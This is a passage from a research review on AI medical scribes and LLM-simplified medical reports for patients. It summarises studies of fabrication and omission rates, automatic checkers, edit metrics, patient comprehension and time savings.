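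That label is too strong, because a sentence can be similar to a claim without supporting it. "Stop tacrolimus" and "Continue tacrolimus" are about the same drug and the same kind of decision, and could well score above 0.70. A doctor who relied on the label instead of clicking the link would miss the mistake.

The 46 medical students and doctors who tried this software rated its usability 86.25 out of 100 on average. They liked being able to check only the statements that mattered. Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether the links saved time or helped anyone find an error. All three own shares in the company that makes the software.

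*Traceable Text* (2024) measured readers' performance, though not with clinical notes. Readers answered questions faster and more accurately if phrases in a summary were linked to the source, especially when the summary contained fabrications. The study used one kind of text and a narrow type of question.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They had only the record for some patients, and also a generated summary with references at the bottom for others. The summary made little difference to the average time (9.5 minutes against 10.3) or to accuracy (86.7% against 88.1%), and both differences could be due to chance. Seven of the eight physicians nevertheless said it would save them time. The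 physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling down to them, and suggested showing the source when the cursor passes over a statement. Nobody used the summary without references, so the study can't show what the references contributed.

Even if the links were perfect, some statements would have no source in the transcript to link to. In *ACI-BENCH*, 5% of note sentences in one set of consultations and 16% in the other had no matching sentence in the transcript. Links also can't lead a clinician to something the draft has left out.

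### Automatic checks

Software can also check the draft before the clinician sees it. Abridge's scribe compares each claim with the transcript and grades how well the transcript supports it and how much harm it could do. It then rewrites or removes unsupported claims, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's own tests, reported by Aslim and colleagues, the checker caught 97% of fabrications, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They don't report how often it removes true claims, an error that a clinician would find hard to notice.

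*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) tested a loop in which one program writes a note, another checks it, and the first revises it until the checker accepts it or a set number of rounds run out. The study compared GPT-4.1 with a small model on 250 consultations. The small model can run on a clinic's own device, so the conversation need not go to an outside company.

| | GPT-4.1, up to 3 rounds | Small model, up to 3 rounds | Small model, up to 5 rounds | Reference notes |
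|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the checker accepted | 98.4% | 75.2% | 83.2% | 32.4% |
| Critical fabrications, all notes | 1 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Average rounds | 1.28 | 2.07 | 2.53 | – |
| Median seconds per round | 57.5 | 81.3 | 85.0 | – |

Two additional rounds cut the small model's critical fabrications by more than half. But each round took about 85 seconds, so an average note took roughly three and a half minutes, and the clinician may already be with the next patient by then.

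The last column gives a reason to be careful with such checkers: the checker rejected two-thirds of the reference notes, which were meant to be models of a good note. The reference notes covered 82.5% of the content it checked for, compared with 98.5% for GPT-4.1's notes. Tuning a scribe to pass such a checker could make its notes longer than clinicians want.

A checker can also compare the draft with the patient's health record, as *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does for other generated clinical text. This could expose a dose that the clinician and patient both got wrong in conversation. But the record may contain old errors that were copied forward, and it can't confirm a symptom that began this morning.

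Omissions are harder for automatic checks too. Fox and colleagues found that language models are better at verifying what is in a note than at noticing what is absent. In one invented example from their instructions for a checker, a doctor tells a patient with high blood pressure to continue the same medication and return in a year. The note's plan is just "Annual follow-up", which omits the medication, but the example answer passes it because every claim has a basis in the transcript.

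*CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible omissions in summaries of medical texts. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed some summaries with the flags and some without, in random order. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omitted content. With flags, the clinicians and software together covered 79.0%. Review took about eight seconds per source sentence with or without flags. Most of the gain came from the flags themselves. The clinicians' own detection improved by 9.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The study did not record whether the clinicians accepted each flag, so we don't know how many omissions they would have corrected in a signed note. Few other studies have directly tested a feature aimed at omissions, the errors clinicians find hardest to see.

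### Templates and personal style

Clinicians often want a draft to sound like their own notes. One user in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025) hoped the scribe would learn each clinician's writing style. Templates are the simplest way to do this, because the clinician sets the headings and level of detail in advance. In Alberta, the health service can add the names of local clinics, doctors and Indigenous communities, which a general product may not recognise.

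Judging by their edits, clinicians' tastes seem to differ most in the history section. Cho and colleagues measured how many everyday terms each clinician typically added or removed. The middle half of clinicians spanned a range of about 36 terms for the history but only 4 for the physical examination. Part of this difference arises because histories are longer.

Repeatedly editing the prompt does not guarantee a better draft. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small pilot in palliative care, resident physicians reviewed each note and edited the prompt before the next visit. Their ratings of the notes' accuracy, organisation and usefulness were mixed over time.

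Software could instead learn from the clinician's corrections. Jeong and colleagues distinguish edits that most clinicians would make, such as naming the antibiotics a patient received, from personal ones, such as leaving out a detail that a colleague would keep. The common edits could improve the product for everyone, but personal edits should affect only that clinician's drafts so that one doctor's habits don't appear in another's notes.

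Abridge's models do not learn automatically from edits. Before the company releases a new version, clinicians compare its notes with the current version's without knowing which is which, and then a small group of users tries it. This process is slower than automatic learning and can frustrate a doctor who corrects the same phrase every day. But the scribe doesn't change from week to week, so clinicians can learn which mistakes to look for. The process also avoids treating a doctor's failure to correct an error as approval.

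Another option is to let the clinician tell the software what to change. *Editing with AI* (2025) compared this with direct editing when doctors revised generated answers to patients' questions. Direct editing left informal phrasing, punctuation errors or bad grammar in nine answers by six doctors, and the researchers found no such problems when the software made the changes. The software could also apply one correction everywhere it was needed. All three doctors who discussed using a smartphone preferred giving instructions on one. However, software that rewrites the text may alter something the doctor has already checked, a problem Babylon avoided with its add-only note.

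### How long the notes become

Yazdany's talk included a finding by Stults and colleagues that notes grew from an average of 5,683 characters to 5,961 with an AI scribe. The study compared the notes of 92 clinicians at Sutter Health in California during the three months before and after they received Abridge's scribe in 2024. The 5% increase is modest, since notes at the Oregon university had grown at about that rate every year before scribes existed. Time in notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. The study had no control group, and its participants included clinical leaders and technology enthusiasts.

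Notes can be shorter with an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes at Stanford were 690 characters shorter with a scribe, after adjusting for the patient's age, urgency and number of diagnoses. The physicians chose which patients to use it for, so other differences between the patients may have contributed. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the drafts were apparently too short. The median draft had 168 words, and physicians typically added 50 and deleted none. Clinicians at Irvine, by contrast, mostly deleted text from their drafts.

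Average length also does not show changes in what a note contains. Yazdany's typical history for a patient used to be three short statements about skin lesions, joint pain and blood pressure. With a scribe it ran to several paragraphs, including a trip to Asia, a discoloured toenail and advice from a practitioner of Chinese medicine. Some of this may matter to the patient or to another doctor, but a colleague looking for information about the lupus has more to read. Occasionally the software repeats itself at great length. Jodyn Platt, speaking at the same workshop, showed a draft which said that a patient had no pain lifting her leg to get in and out of a car, then repeated the sentence for a bus, a kayak, a yacht and more than 30 other vehicles.

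A clinician would delete that passage at once. Ordinary excess is more of a problem because each sentence is harmless and cutting the excess takes effort. A setting for shorter drafts would help some clinicians, but a shorter draft might leave out a pertinent negative. None of these studies gave clinicians short and long drafts of the same visit and compared how many errors they found.

### What a low edit count means

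Companies and health systems often judge a scribe by how much physicians edit its notes, since the software can record this automatically. Aslim and colleagues found that physicians kept 80% to 90% of the generated text unchanged, and that the share rose with experience. They attribute the rise to physicians learning to structure their visits and work with the scribe. The share would also rise if physicians trusted the scribe more and read less carefully. The study did not check the notes for errors.

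The figure also covers only the notes that physicians kept, and on average they kept the generated note in 29% of recorded sessions. If a physician discards a bad draft and starts again, that draft doesn't lower the share of text accepted.

Suppose 30 of 100 drafts contain an error worth correcting. A clinician who corrects every error and changes nothing else leaves 70 drafts unedited, while a colleague who catches errors in only five drafts leaves 95 unedited. The scribe therefore appears to work better for the less careful clinician if unedited drafts are counted as successes.

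A draft that needs few edits can still take a lot of work to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafted reports on 24 patients and changed an estimated 8.3% of the text. They reported no significant time saving, because they were responsible for the whole report and had to check all of it.

Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) had primary care doctors review notes from simulated consultations, including notes by an AI system that had questioned the patients itself. The doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances, and many of their edits shortened the text. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after the edits. The doctors may have been adapting the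 notes to their own taste, or the evaluators may have missed improvements that a working colleague would value. An unedited note is ambiguous because the draft may have been good or the clinician may have read it carelessly, so a health system would have to audit some of these notes to find out which.

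## How well does AI explain medical reports to patients?

Language models can rewrite a medical report as a patient-facing explanation, which tells the patient in ordinary words what the report says and what it means for them. But the patients who most need an explanation are poorly placed to notice a mistake in it. A clinician checking a draft note took part in the consultation and knows what the terms mean, while a patient reading a scan report at home usually has neither advantage. One specialist wrote the report for another, and the patient may never have met either.

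### Reading the result before anyone explains it

The 21st Century Cures Act, the US law that gives patients quick access to their notes, also covers test results, and British patients can read scan reports in the NHS App. Patients may therefore read a report before a clinician can discuss it with them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of someone learning of a fetal death this way. Patients still prefer to know their results before an appointment so that they can prepare for it.

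Medical reports are hard for patients to understand, and not only because of their vocabulary. On a common readability scale, the CT reports that Alabed and colleagues reviewed required about 13 years of schooling, while the average reading age in the UK is around nine. In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, several people read a laboratory's report on a tissue sample and then said they would wait for the results, not realising that the report contained the diagnosis. A few understood too little to think of a question.

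Many patients ask their doctor to explain their medical reports. Primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) are getting more phone calls about scan reports, according to *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Britain's Royal College of Radiologists has warned that radiology departments can't answer large numbers of patients' questions. Few hospitals could spare radiologists to write a second, plainer version of every report, so researchers have turned to language models.

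### An early study with cancer reports

*Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (Sun, Reiter and colleagues, 2024) examines reports that are especially difficult to explain. Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists write them for each other to record the meetings where they agree on a cancer patient's treatment. One plan in the study read "If for XRT, JG to see patient", where XRT means radiotherapy and JG is presumably a colleague.

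A colorectal surgeon and an oncologist wrote six realistic reports, four about bowel cancer and two about prostate cancer, because using real ones would have raised privacy problems. The researchers gave the reports to the web version of GPT-4 with questions drawn from cancer charities' websites, patient forums and clinicians' experience. Some questions came from an imagined patient, who wanted an explanation of the report or advice on matters such as anxiety and money. Others came from an imagined doctor, who wanted a letter to the patient or suggestions for care.

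In a pilot, the two specialists checked the answers to 184 prompts. One answer gave a patient's current PSA level as 5.0, but it had fallen from 5.0 to 0.2 after surgery. PSA is a protein in the blood that doctors use to track prostate cancer, so a patient who believed the answer might think the operation had failed. Another answer expanded "CNP" to "Certified Nurse Practitioner", although the letters were a doctor's initials.

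Eight lay people and five clinicians then marked problems in a selection of answers, with the reports in front of them. The lay people did not have cancer and had to imagine that they did. Sun and colleagues give the average number of problems per answer, from which the totals follow:

| | Lay readers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 23 | 27 |
| Accuracy problems | 4 | 18 |
| Language problems | 3 | 40 |
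| Content problems | 35 | 46 |
| All problems per answer | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| "Handled the question well" (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The study's text gives the lay readers' average as 1.52 problems per answer, but that average includes only content problems, while the clinicians' average includes all three kinds. When both groups' problems are counted the same way, clinicians marked about twice as many per answer as lay readers did.

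The gap was widest for accuracy and language. The two groups marked different sets of answers, and nobody knows how many of the clinicians' 18 problems a lay reader saw, so the gap does not show that lay readers missed 14 factual mistakes. It is consistent, though, with Sun and colleagues' observation that lay readers found inaccuracies hard to identify.

Clinicians marked 18 accuracy problems, none of them in the eight answers that explained a report to a patient. Fifteen were in answers that gave advice, to either the patient or the doctor, and three were in letters. GPT-4 seems to have been safer when it only had to restate what was on the page, though the PSA mistake shows that it could get this wrong too.

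Clinicians disliked the language of the letters most, marking 25 problems with it in five letters. Some wording was American, such as "external radiation therapy" for what British doctors call external beam radiotherapy. Some was too sentimental. One clinician thought that "Remember you are not alone in this journey" would suit a company better than a doctor. The most worrying phrase was advice to "get your affairs in order", because a doctor said patients would take it to mean they were dying.

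Lay readers mostly complained that answers were vague, full of jargon or beside the point. One reader wanted to know why the team had chosen active surveillance, which means monitoring a cancer before deciding whether to treat it. The answer was only that the team was considering all the options, including surveillance.

Finally, a workshop of 23 people, including seven clinicians, five people who had had cancer and one carer, discussed some of the answers. They did not see the original reports, so they could judge how the answers read but not whether they were correct. Almost all the patients said they would struggle to trust ChatGPT without checking its answers elsewhere, and both patients and doctors wanted a doctor to check the answers. One participant trusted doctors because doctors spend seven years at medical school and have long experience.

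Sun and colleagues used the early 2024 version of GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so newer studies are a better guide to accuracy. The complaints about tone and relevance are more likely to still apply, because they depend on what a particular patient wants to know.

### Patients say they understand more

The best-known trial since then, *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification of Oncologic CT Reports* (Prucker et al., 2025), took place in Munich in spring 2025. It recruited 200 adults with cancer who were having routine CT scans to see how their disease was responding. Half received a standard report, and half received a version simplified by Llama 3.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. A radiologist had to review each simplified version.

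Patients with the simplified reports typically took two minutes to read them, compared with seven minutes for the other group. They also rated the reading less demanding and the report more useful, and their odds of giving a higher rating for comprehension were about 13 times those of the other group.

These are large effects, but the patients judged their own understanding, and someone can feel confident after reading a clear explanation that is wrong. The patients also knew which kind of report they had, and the researchers alternated the two kinds rather than assigning them at random, so staff could have predicted which kind the next patient would get.

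Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. They rated 4% of the reports as having a severe factual error and 4% as having a severe omission, so between 4% and 8% had at least one of these faults, depending on how many had both. The researchers told The ASCO Post that patients should not use chatbots to simplify their reports without a physician's help (*AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports*, 2025).

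Alabed and colleagues pooled 38 studies of simplified scan reports. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 for original reports and 4.04 for simplified ones. About 7% of the simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one. That 0.9% may be closer than it looks to the Munich figure of 4% for severe factual errors. The 0.9% comes from only two studies, and the Munich figure comes from 100 reports, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

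Some of the pooled evidence is thin. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, patients were confident that they understood 26% of the original reports and 98% of the summaries, but the 118 ratings behind each percentage came from four patients. None of the 38 studies covered patients who put their own reports into a chatbot, which is probably how most people now get an explanation.

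### Tests of understanding

A few recent studies tested readers with questions about the report instead of asking them to rate their own understanding. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) randomly gave patients at a hospital in Mainz one of five documents, in either the original or a version simplified by ChatGPT. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did the same online with a single brain scan report. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite a fictional discharge letter, and tested one version on the general public and a longer one on medical and nursing students in Turin.

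| Document | Readers tested | Score with original | Score with simplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hospital documents, Mainz | 439 | 62% | 82% |
| Brain scan report, online | 803 | 5.61 out of 7 | 5.78 out of 7 |
| Discharge letter, general public | 341 | 2 out of 5 (median) | 4 out of 5 (median) |
| Longer discharge letter, students | 791 | 3 out of 6 (median) | 4 out of 6 (median) |

Simplified versions did better in every row, which is stronger evidence than favourable ratings, but the size of the gain varied widely. Readers of the brain scan report gained less than a fifth of a point, mainly because those who read the original already got 80% of the answers right. An explanation can't raise scores much if the questions are easy or the readers already know the terms.

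The online sample was also odd, because more than nine in ten participants had a degree, yet most scored only "marginal" on a standard test of health literacy. Each earned 25 cents for the survey, and some may have clicked through it without reading carefully. Careless answers would make any real difference between the reports look smaller.

In Mainz, the gain was clear for the MRI report (80% of answers correct against 54%) but not for the pathology report, where the difference could have been due to chance. Stephan and colleagues tested only one document of each kind, so the pathology result may reflect that text more than pathology reports in general. They also generated ten simplified versions of each document and checked them all for missing content before choosing one, whereas a patient using a chatbot gets the first answer and has no checklist.

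The Turin study shows why reading level is a poor substitute for testing readers. A standard Italian readability formula, on which higher scores mean easier text, gave the original letter for the public 49.9 and the rewritten one 48.6, yet readers' typical test score doubled with the rewritten letter. Such formulas count letters, words and sentences. GPT-4 was told to organise the letter more clearly and explain things explicitly, and these changes probably helped more than shorter words did.

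The rewritten letter helped readers who had never worked or studied in healthcare the most. They typically scored 1 with the original letter and 3.5 with the rewritten one, compared with 3 and 4 for readers who had.

Neither Turin group got better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment. Plainer language does little to make a date easier to find, and a patient who understands the diagnosis but misses the appointment may be worse off than one who attends without understanding the diagnosis. Putting the date at the top might help more than any rewriting.

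All of these readers were studying a document about someone else. They could take their time and had no reason to be afraid. It is still unknown whether frightened patients learn as much from explanations of their own results.

### What gets lost or added on the way

Most errors in simplified reports are less obvious than an invented disease. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors by altering the conclusions of real CT and MRI reports and checking whether the changes appeared in the patient's version. The method resembles planting errors in drafts for clinicians to find, but here the software was supposed to pass the altered facts on.

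In one example, the original conclusion described mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with no evidence of inflammation. The researchers changed "mild" to "severe" and "no evidence" to "cannot exclude". A faithful explanation of the altered report would mention severe thickening and say that the doctors could not rule out inflammation. The team ran six models on 300 reports with various changes, and GPT-5 compared the results. These are the shares of changed words that two of the better models failed to pass on:

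| Kind of word changed | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the body | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Degree of certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The models usually named the right disease but were less reliable about where it was, how bad it was and how sure the radiologist was. A patient needs those details to know whether to worry. In 24 of 46 cases, GPT-5-mini failed to convey "suspicious", a word that often signals possible cancer.

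The true failure rates are probably somewhat lower. The researchers searched GPT-5's list of differences for the exact words they had inserted, so a summary that conveyed the change in other words could count as a failure. Some altered reports contained up to 16 changes and may have made little medical sense, and a model could reasonably leave contradictions out of its summary or resolve them. The models date from 2025, and the strongest current ones may do better.

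The models also added information that was not in the reports. By GPT-5's count, this happened in 28% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries of reports with changed words. The researchers examined 100 additions individually and found that 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report did not support, while only two were invented diseases. Some of the advice may have been harmless, but it could also lead a patient to ask for a scan that no doctor had suggested.

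Two radiologists found it hard to agree on what counted as an addition. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question can come close to 0.5. They also seem to have been stricter than GPT-5. At least two of the three judges (GPT-5 and the radiologists) found an addition in 66 of the 105 summaries that all three checked, so GPT-5's percentages may be too low.

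Even an accurate explanation can have the wrong emphasis. Sunshine and colleagues report that raters said in 18% of responses that a ChatGPT summary had underplayed an important finding, and in 12% that it had overplayed a minor one. Radiologists in *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* objected to a summary that called a haemangioma in the liver a "tumour". A haemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, so the word is technically correct, but a cancer patient would probably take it to mean that the cancer had spread.

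Other mistakes come from guessing at parts of the patient's history. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline for simplification* tested a tool on 100 reports about bowel cancer, and radiologists judged 97 of the explanations accurate. One of the other three wrongly described thickening left by an operation as a return of the cancer. The tool also omitted minor findings, such as kidney cysts, from 39 explanations. This may be kinder to most patients, but those who later find a cyst mentioned in the original report may wonder what else was left out.

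Choosing a model trained on medical text does not solve these problems. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than GPT-5-mini in Paschali and colleagues' test. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MEDLAYXPLAIN*, compared 33 models that describe medical images and found that the medical ones were good at writing for experts but worse at writing for patients. General-purpose models' writing was easier to understand but less precise. Software did the scoring, so patients might rank the models differently.

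### Worry and what to do next

The evidence is mixed on whether plainer medical reports make patients less anxious. In a UCSF study that RSNA describes, 1,815 online volunteers imagined receiving three lung cancer screening reports, ranging from clear to highly suspicious. They said they felt less anxious after reading the simplified versions and were more willing to wait for an appointment instead of phoning the doctor the same day.

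However, they had read the original of each report first, so almost any second look at the same news with the terms explained might have reassured them. Alarifi and colleagues gave each person only one version, and average anxiety was almost the same (3.23 out of 5 with the original and 3.24 with the simplified report).

Alarifi and colleagues conclude more boldly that people become more anxious as they understand more, which they call the "paradox of clarity". They base this on a weak correlation between understanding and anxiety across all participants. But the simplified report improved understanding so little that the experiment could hardly have detected any resulting rise in anxiety. The correlation may instead arise because people who read attentively score higher on understanding and also take the news more seriously.

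Practical instructions are a separate difficulty. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* reports that some of the UCSF volunteers still chose the wrong next step when a report called for action. This resembles the missed appointment date in Turin. A radiologist's report may contain little about what happens next, because the doctor who ordered the scan normally decides that. Software that explains such a report must either leave the next step open or add one without support. Models sometimes add one, since Paschali and colleagues counted cases of unsupported follow-up advice.

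An explanation might do more good as preparation for an appointment than as a replacement for one. *Enhancing physician-patient communication in oncology using GPT-4* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that with simplified cancer imaging reports, conversations between doctor and patient shortened from almost 19 minutes to just over 12, while patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.51 to 7.83. A shorter conversation is welcome if the patient no longer needs the terms explained, but less so if the patient has stopped asking questions. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials in Dresden that should help show which is happening. Neurosurgery patients would receive a medically checked, plain-language translation of their documents before the consultation,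 and the researchers would measure the quality of the conversation.

### Rules, explained notes and chatbots

Software was explaining medical data to families long before ChatGPT. In *Generating Affective Natural Language for Parents of Neonatal Infants* (2011), Saad Mahamood and Ehud Reiter, who later worked on the ChatGPT study with Sun, described a program that wrote reports for parents of premature babies in intensive care. It used rules written by its developers to turn information from each baby's electronic record into ordinary language.

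As a hypothetical example, if a baby needed 40% oxygen yesterday and 30% today, a rule could make the program print "Your baby needs less extra oxygen than yesterday." The sentence would appear only when the numbers justified it, and a clinician could approve the wording once for every family. Rules of this kind can't produce a made-up diagnosis, but they can repeat a wrong number from the record, and they can't explain events the developers did not foresee.

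Mahamood and Reiter also wrote rules for emotional tone. They had planned to use gentler wording only for parents the program predicted would be very stressed, but everyone in their evaluation preferred it, whatever their predicted stress. Clinicians in the ChatGPT study, by contrast, found the emotional language excessive. Parents of a sick baby may want more warmth than clinicians think appropriate, or the developers may have chosen their words better than GPT-4 did. A reader's preference for a report also doesn't show that they understood it.

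For *Explainable Notes* (2024), Hita Kambhamettu and colleagues instead watched patients read a clinical note and asked what would have helped. They then proposed a note that keeps the clinician's text and adds explanations. It would point out the important parts, explain individual phrases and show how the clinician reasoned from one point to the next. In the twisted ankle note, for example, a patient could select "no bony tenderness" and learn that pressing on the bone did not hurt, and why that mattered.

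With this design, patients can always see what the clinician wrote. Alabed and colleagues found that patients want the original and simplified reports side by side for the same reason. An explanation of a single phrase is also easier to check than a whole rewritten report, although it can still be wrong. *Explainable Notes* is a proposal based on what patients said they needed, and it would take a test of understanding to show whether they learn more from it than from a plain summary.

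A chatbot lets patients ask questions, but this is little help to those who understand too little to ask one. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that leads the conversation. They first trained a small language model on artificial conversations about hospital discharge notes. They then trained it in conversations with a second model playing the patient, rewarding it according to how well that "patient" answered questions about the note afterwards. The training therefore aimed directly at understanding rather than readability.

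In one experiment, 13 students played patients and spent 15 minutes learning about a discharge note they could not see. Those taught by a chatbot then answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for those taught by another student and 75% for those taught by an expert. Each group had only four or five students, so one poor score could have erased the chatbot's lead over the student teachers.

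## Which lessons carry over from clinicians' notes to explanations for patients?

Sun and colleagues tested ChatGPT's explanations of cancer reports without first studying how doctors explain such reports. They ended by recommending that researchers study doctors' practice first, and gave Babylon's work on note-taking as an example. Following their advice means starting with how clinicians now explain results and reports.

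### How clinicians explain results without AI

GPs in the west of England choose how to tell patients their blood test results mostly out of habit, according to *'I guess I'll wait to hear'* (Watson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 19 GPs and 28 patients about particular blood tests, so they could compare the two sides' accounts. A patient might get a phone call, a text, a letter or an appointment, or might have to ring the receptionist, and methods varied even between doctors in the same practice. One GP was sure that a patient with a raised marker of inflammation would call if he got worse. The patient said he had "never, ever asked for my test results" and assumed that someone would tell him if anything was wrong.

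Texts to patients save GPs time because the system usually blocks replies. Some GPs still end their texts by inviting questions, but one patient knew of no way to ask except by booking an appointment or a phone call.

Nankervis, Huntley and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, reviewed 71 studies, most of poor quality and none a randomised trial. Clinicians preferred to discuss serious results with the patient and to use one-way communication for normal ones. Patients often wanted more information than they got, especially about what would happen next.

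In the US, patients and clinicians now usually discuss test results through written messages. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* surveyed users of patient portals, the websites and apps where patients read their results and write to their clinicians. Of 6,200 respondents who had looked at a recent result, 61% discussed it with a clinician by portal message, 19% at a visit and 18% by phone. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, so the figures may not represent patients who rarely use a portal.

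Patients can ask questions in a conversation, but some doctors give them little chance to. Murtagh, Thomas and Furber (2018), in *Does the delivery of diagnostic news affect the likelihood*, analysed 30 recorded consultations with cancer specialists at a British hospital. In 18, the doctor gave a general verdict such as "fine" and soon moved on, and no patient asked a question before the subject changed. In the other 12, the doctor gave more detail, paused and sometimes showed the patient the scan, and patients did ask questions. The researchers partly defined this second style by how the patient responded, so the split doesn't prove that the doctor's style caused the questions, although a pause would plausibly help.

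Doctors can also see when a patient is confused. The designers of a tool for explaining 3D scans watched consultations before designing it, an approach Babylon's researchers might have recommended. In *Qualitative studies*, they describe patients leaning forward and asking about things they did not understand. They also recorded reassurance and physical contact, which are hard to convey in a letter.

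British hospital specialists have traditionally written to the patient's GP after an appointment, sometimes with a copy to the patient. Hugh Rayner, a retired kidney specialist, began writing directly to patients in 2005. In *Writing to patients*, Rayner (2024) calls this "the most important change to my medical practice" since he became a consultant, partly because it made consultations focus more on the patient's perspective. The medical royal colleges recommended the practice in 2018, but Rayner says only a minority of hospital doctors have adopted it.

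Doctors seem to know how to write letters to patients without training. In *How useful are post consultation letters to patients?* (Roberts and Partridge, 2006), consultants at a London hospital dictated two letters about each of 84 patients, one to the GP and one to the patient. Nobody told them how to write to patients, but they all dropped the usual headings and lists and wrote in a chatty style. The patients' letters were shorter (an average of 352 words against 444) and quicker to dictate. Patients circled 32 items they did not understand or disagreed with in their own letters, and 90 in the GPs' letters.

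Of the 45 GPs who replied, 40 preferred the letter written to them, and their complaints about the patient's letter included its tone and lack of clinical detail. Clinicians want concise medical language they can scan easily, while patients want to know what the findings mean, in a suitable tone. The consultants could write for either reader, so the main obstacle to better letters may be the time it takes to write a second one.

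Babylon's first lesson, to study existing practice before designing a tool, therefore also applies to explanations for patients, but researchers have to study patients as well as clinicians. An interviewer who spoke only to the GP in Watson and colleagues' example would have concluded that the patient knew when to call.

### The other lessons

Most of what Babylon's designers learned needs some adjustment before it applies to patients:

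| Lesson from clinical notes | Does it hold for explanations? |
|---|---|
| Fit the clinician's working day | Yes, but an explanation is often extra work |
| Let a clinician edit the draft | Partly: clinicians can check the facts better than the patient's understanding |
| Keep diagnosis and treatment out of the draft | No: patients need both, though the clinician should decide them |
| Adapt to the individual | Yes, to both the clinician and the patient |
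| Prototype with a hidden human | Probably, with patients as the test users |

### Explanations can add to the working day

Babylon's GPs had to write a note for every call, so a draft replaced some of their typing. But clinicians don't have to explain every result to patients, and even a good draft adds work if the GP would otherwise have texted "normal" or sent nothing.

At Stanford, software built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafts comments on test results for clinicians to edit and send. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) surveyed primary care clinicians who had used it. The clinicians estimated that it typically saved 1.1 minutes per result, but individual answers ranged from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost. Only 93 of the 244 users answered, and the studies of scribes showed that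 clinicians' estimates of time saved are often unreliable.

Of those who answered, 42% felt motivated to send comments more often. A clinician who saves a minute on each comment but writes twice as many may save no time overall, but more patients get an explanation. One clinician had cut back on using the drafts because patients replied with more questions. Those questions add to the clinician's work, though a patient who asks one may have understood enough to know what to ask.

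Researchers have measured time more carefully for drafted replies to patients' messages. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital as they answered 919 messages. The clinicians chose to start from the draft rather than a blank page 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful amount of generated text.

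| Median per reply | Blank page | Draft, with at least a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Length of reply sent | 34 words | 54 words |

Reading the draft took up the time that clinicians saved on writing. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages for which they used one may also have differed from the rest.

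A study in San Diego had a stronger design, because physicians got the software at different times and could be compared with colleagues who were still waiting for it. Physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that a draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message, so waiting for drafts does not explain why replies were no faster.

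Results from New York were slightly better. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. However, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts, and that the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. That makes four unnecessary drafts for every reply, so spending five seconds looking at each would cancel the 20-second saving.

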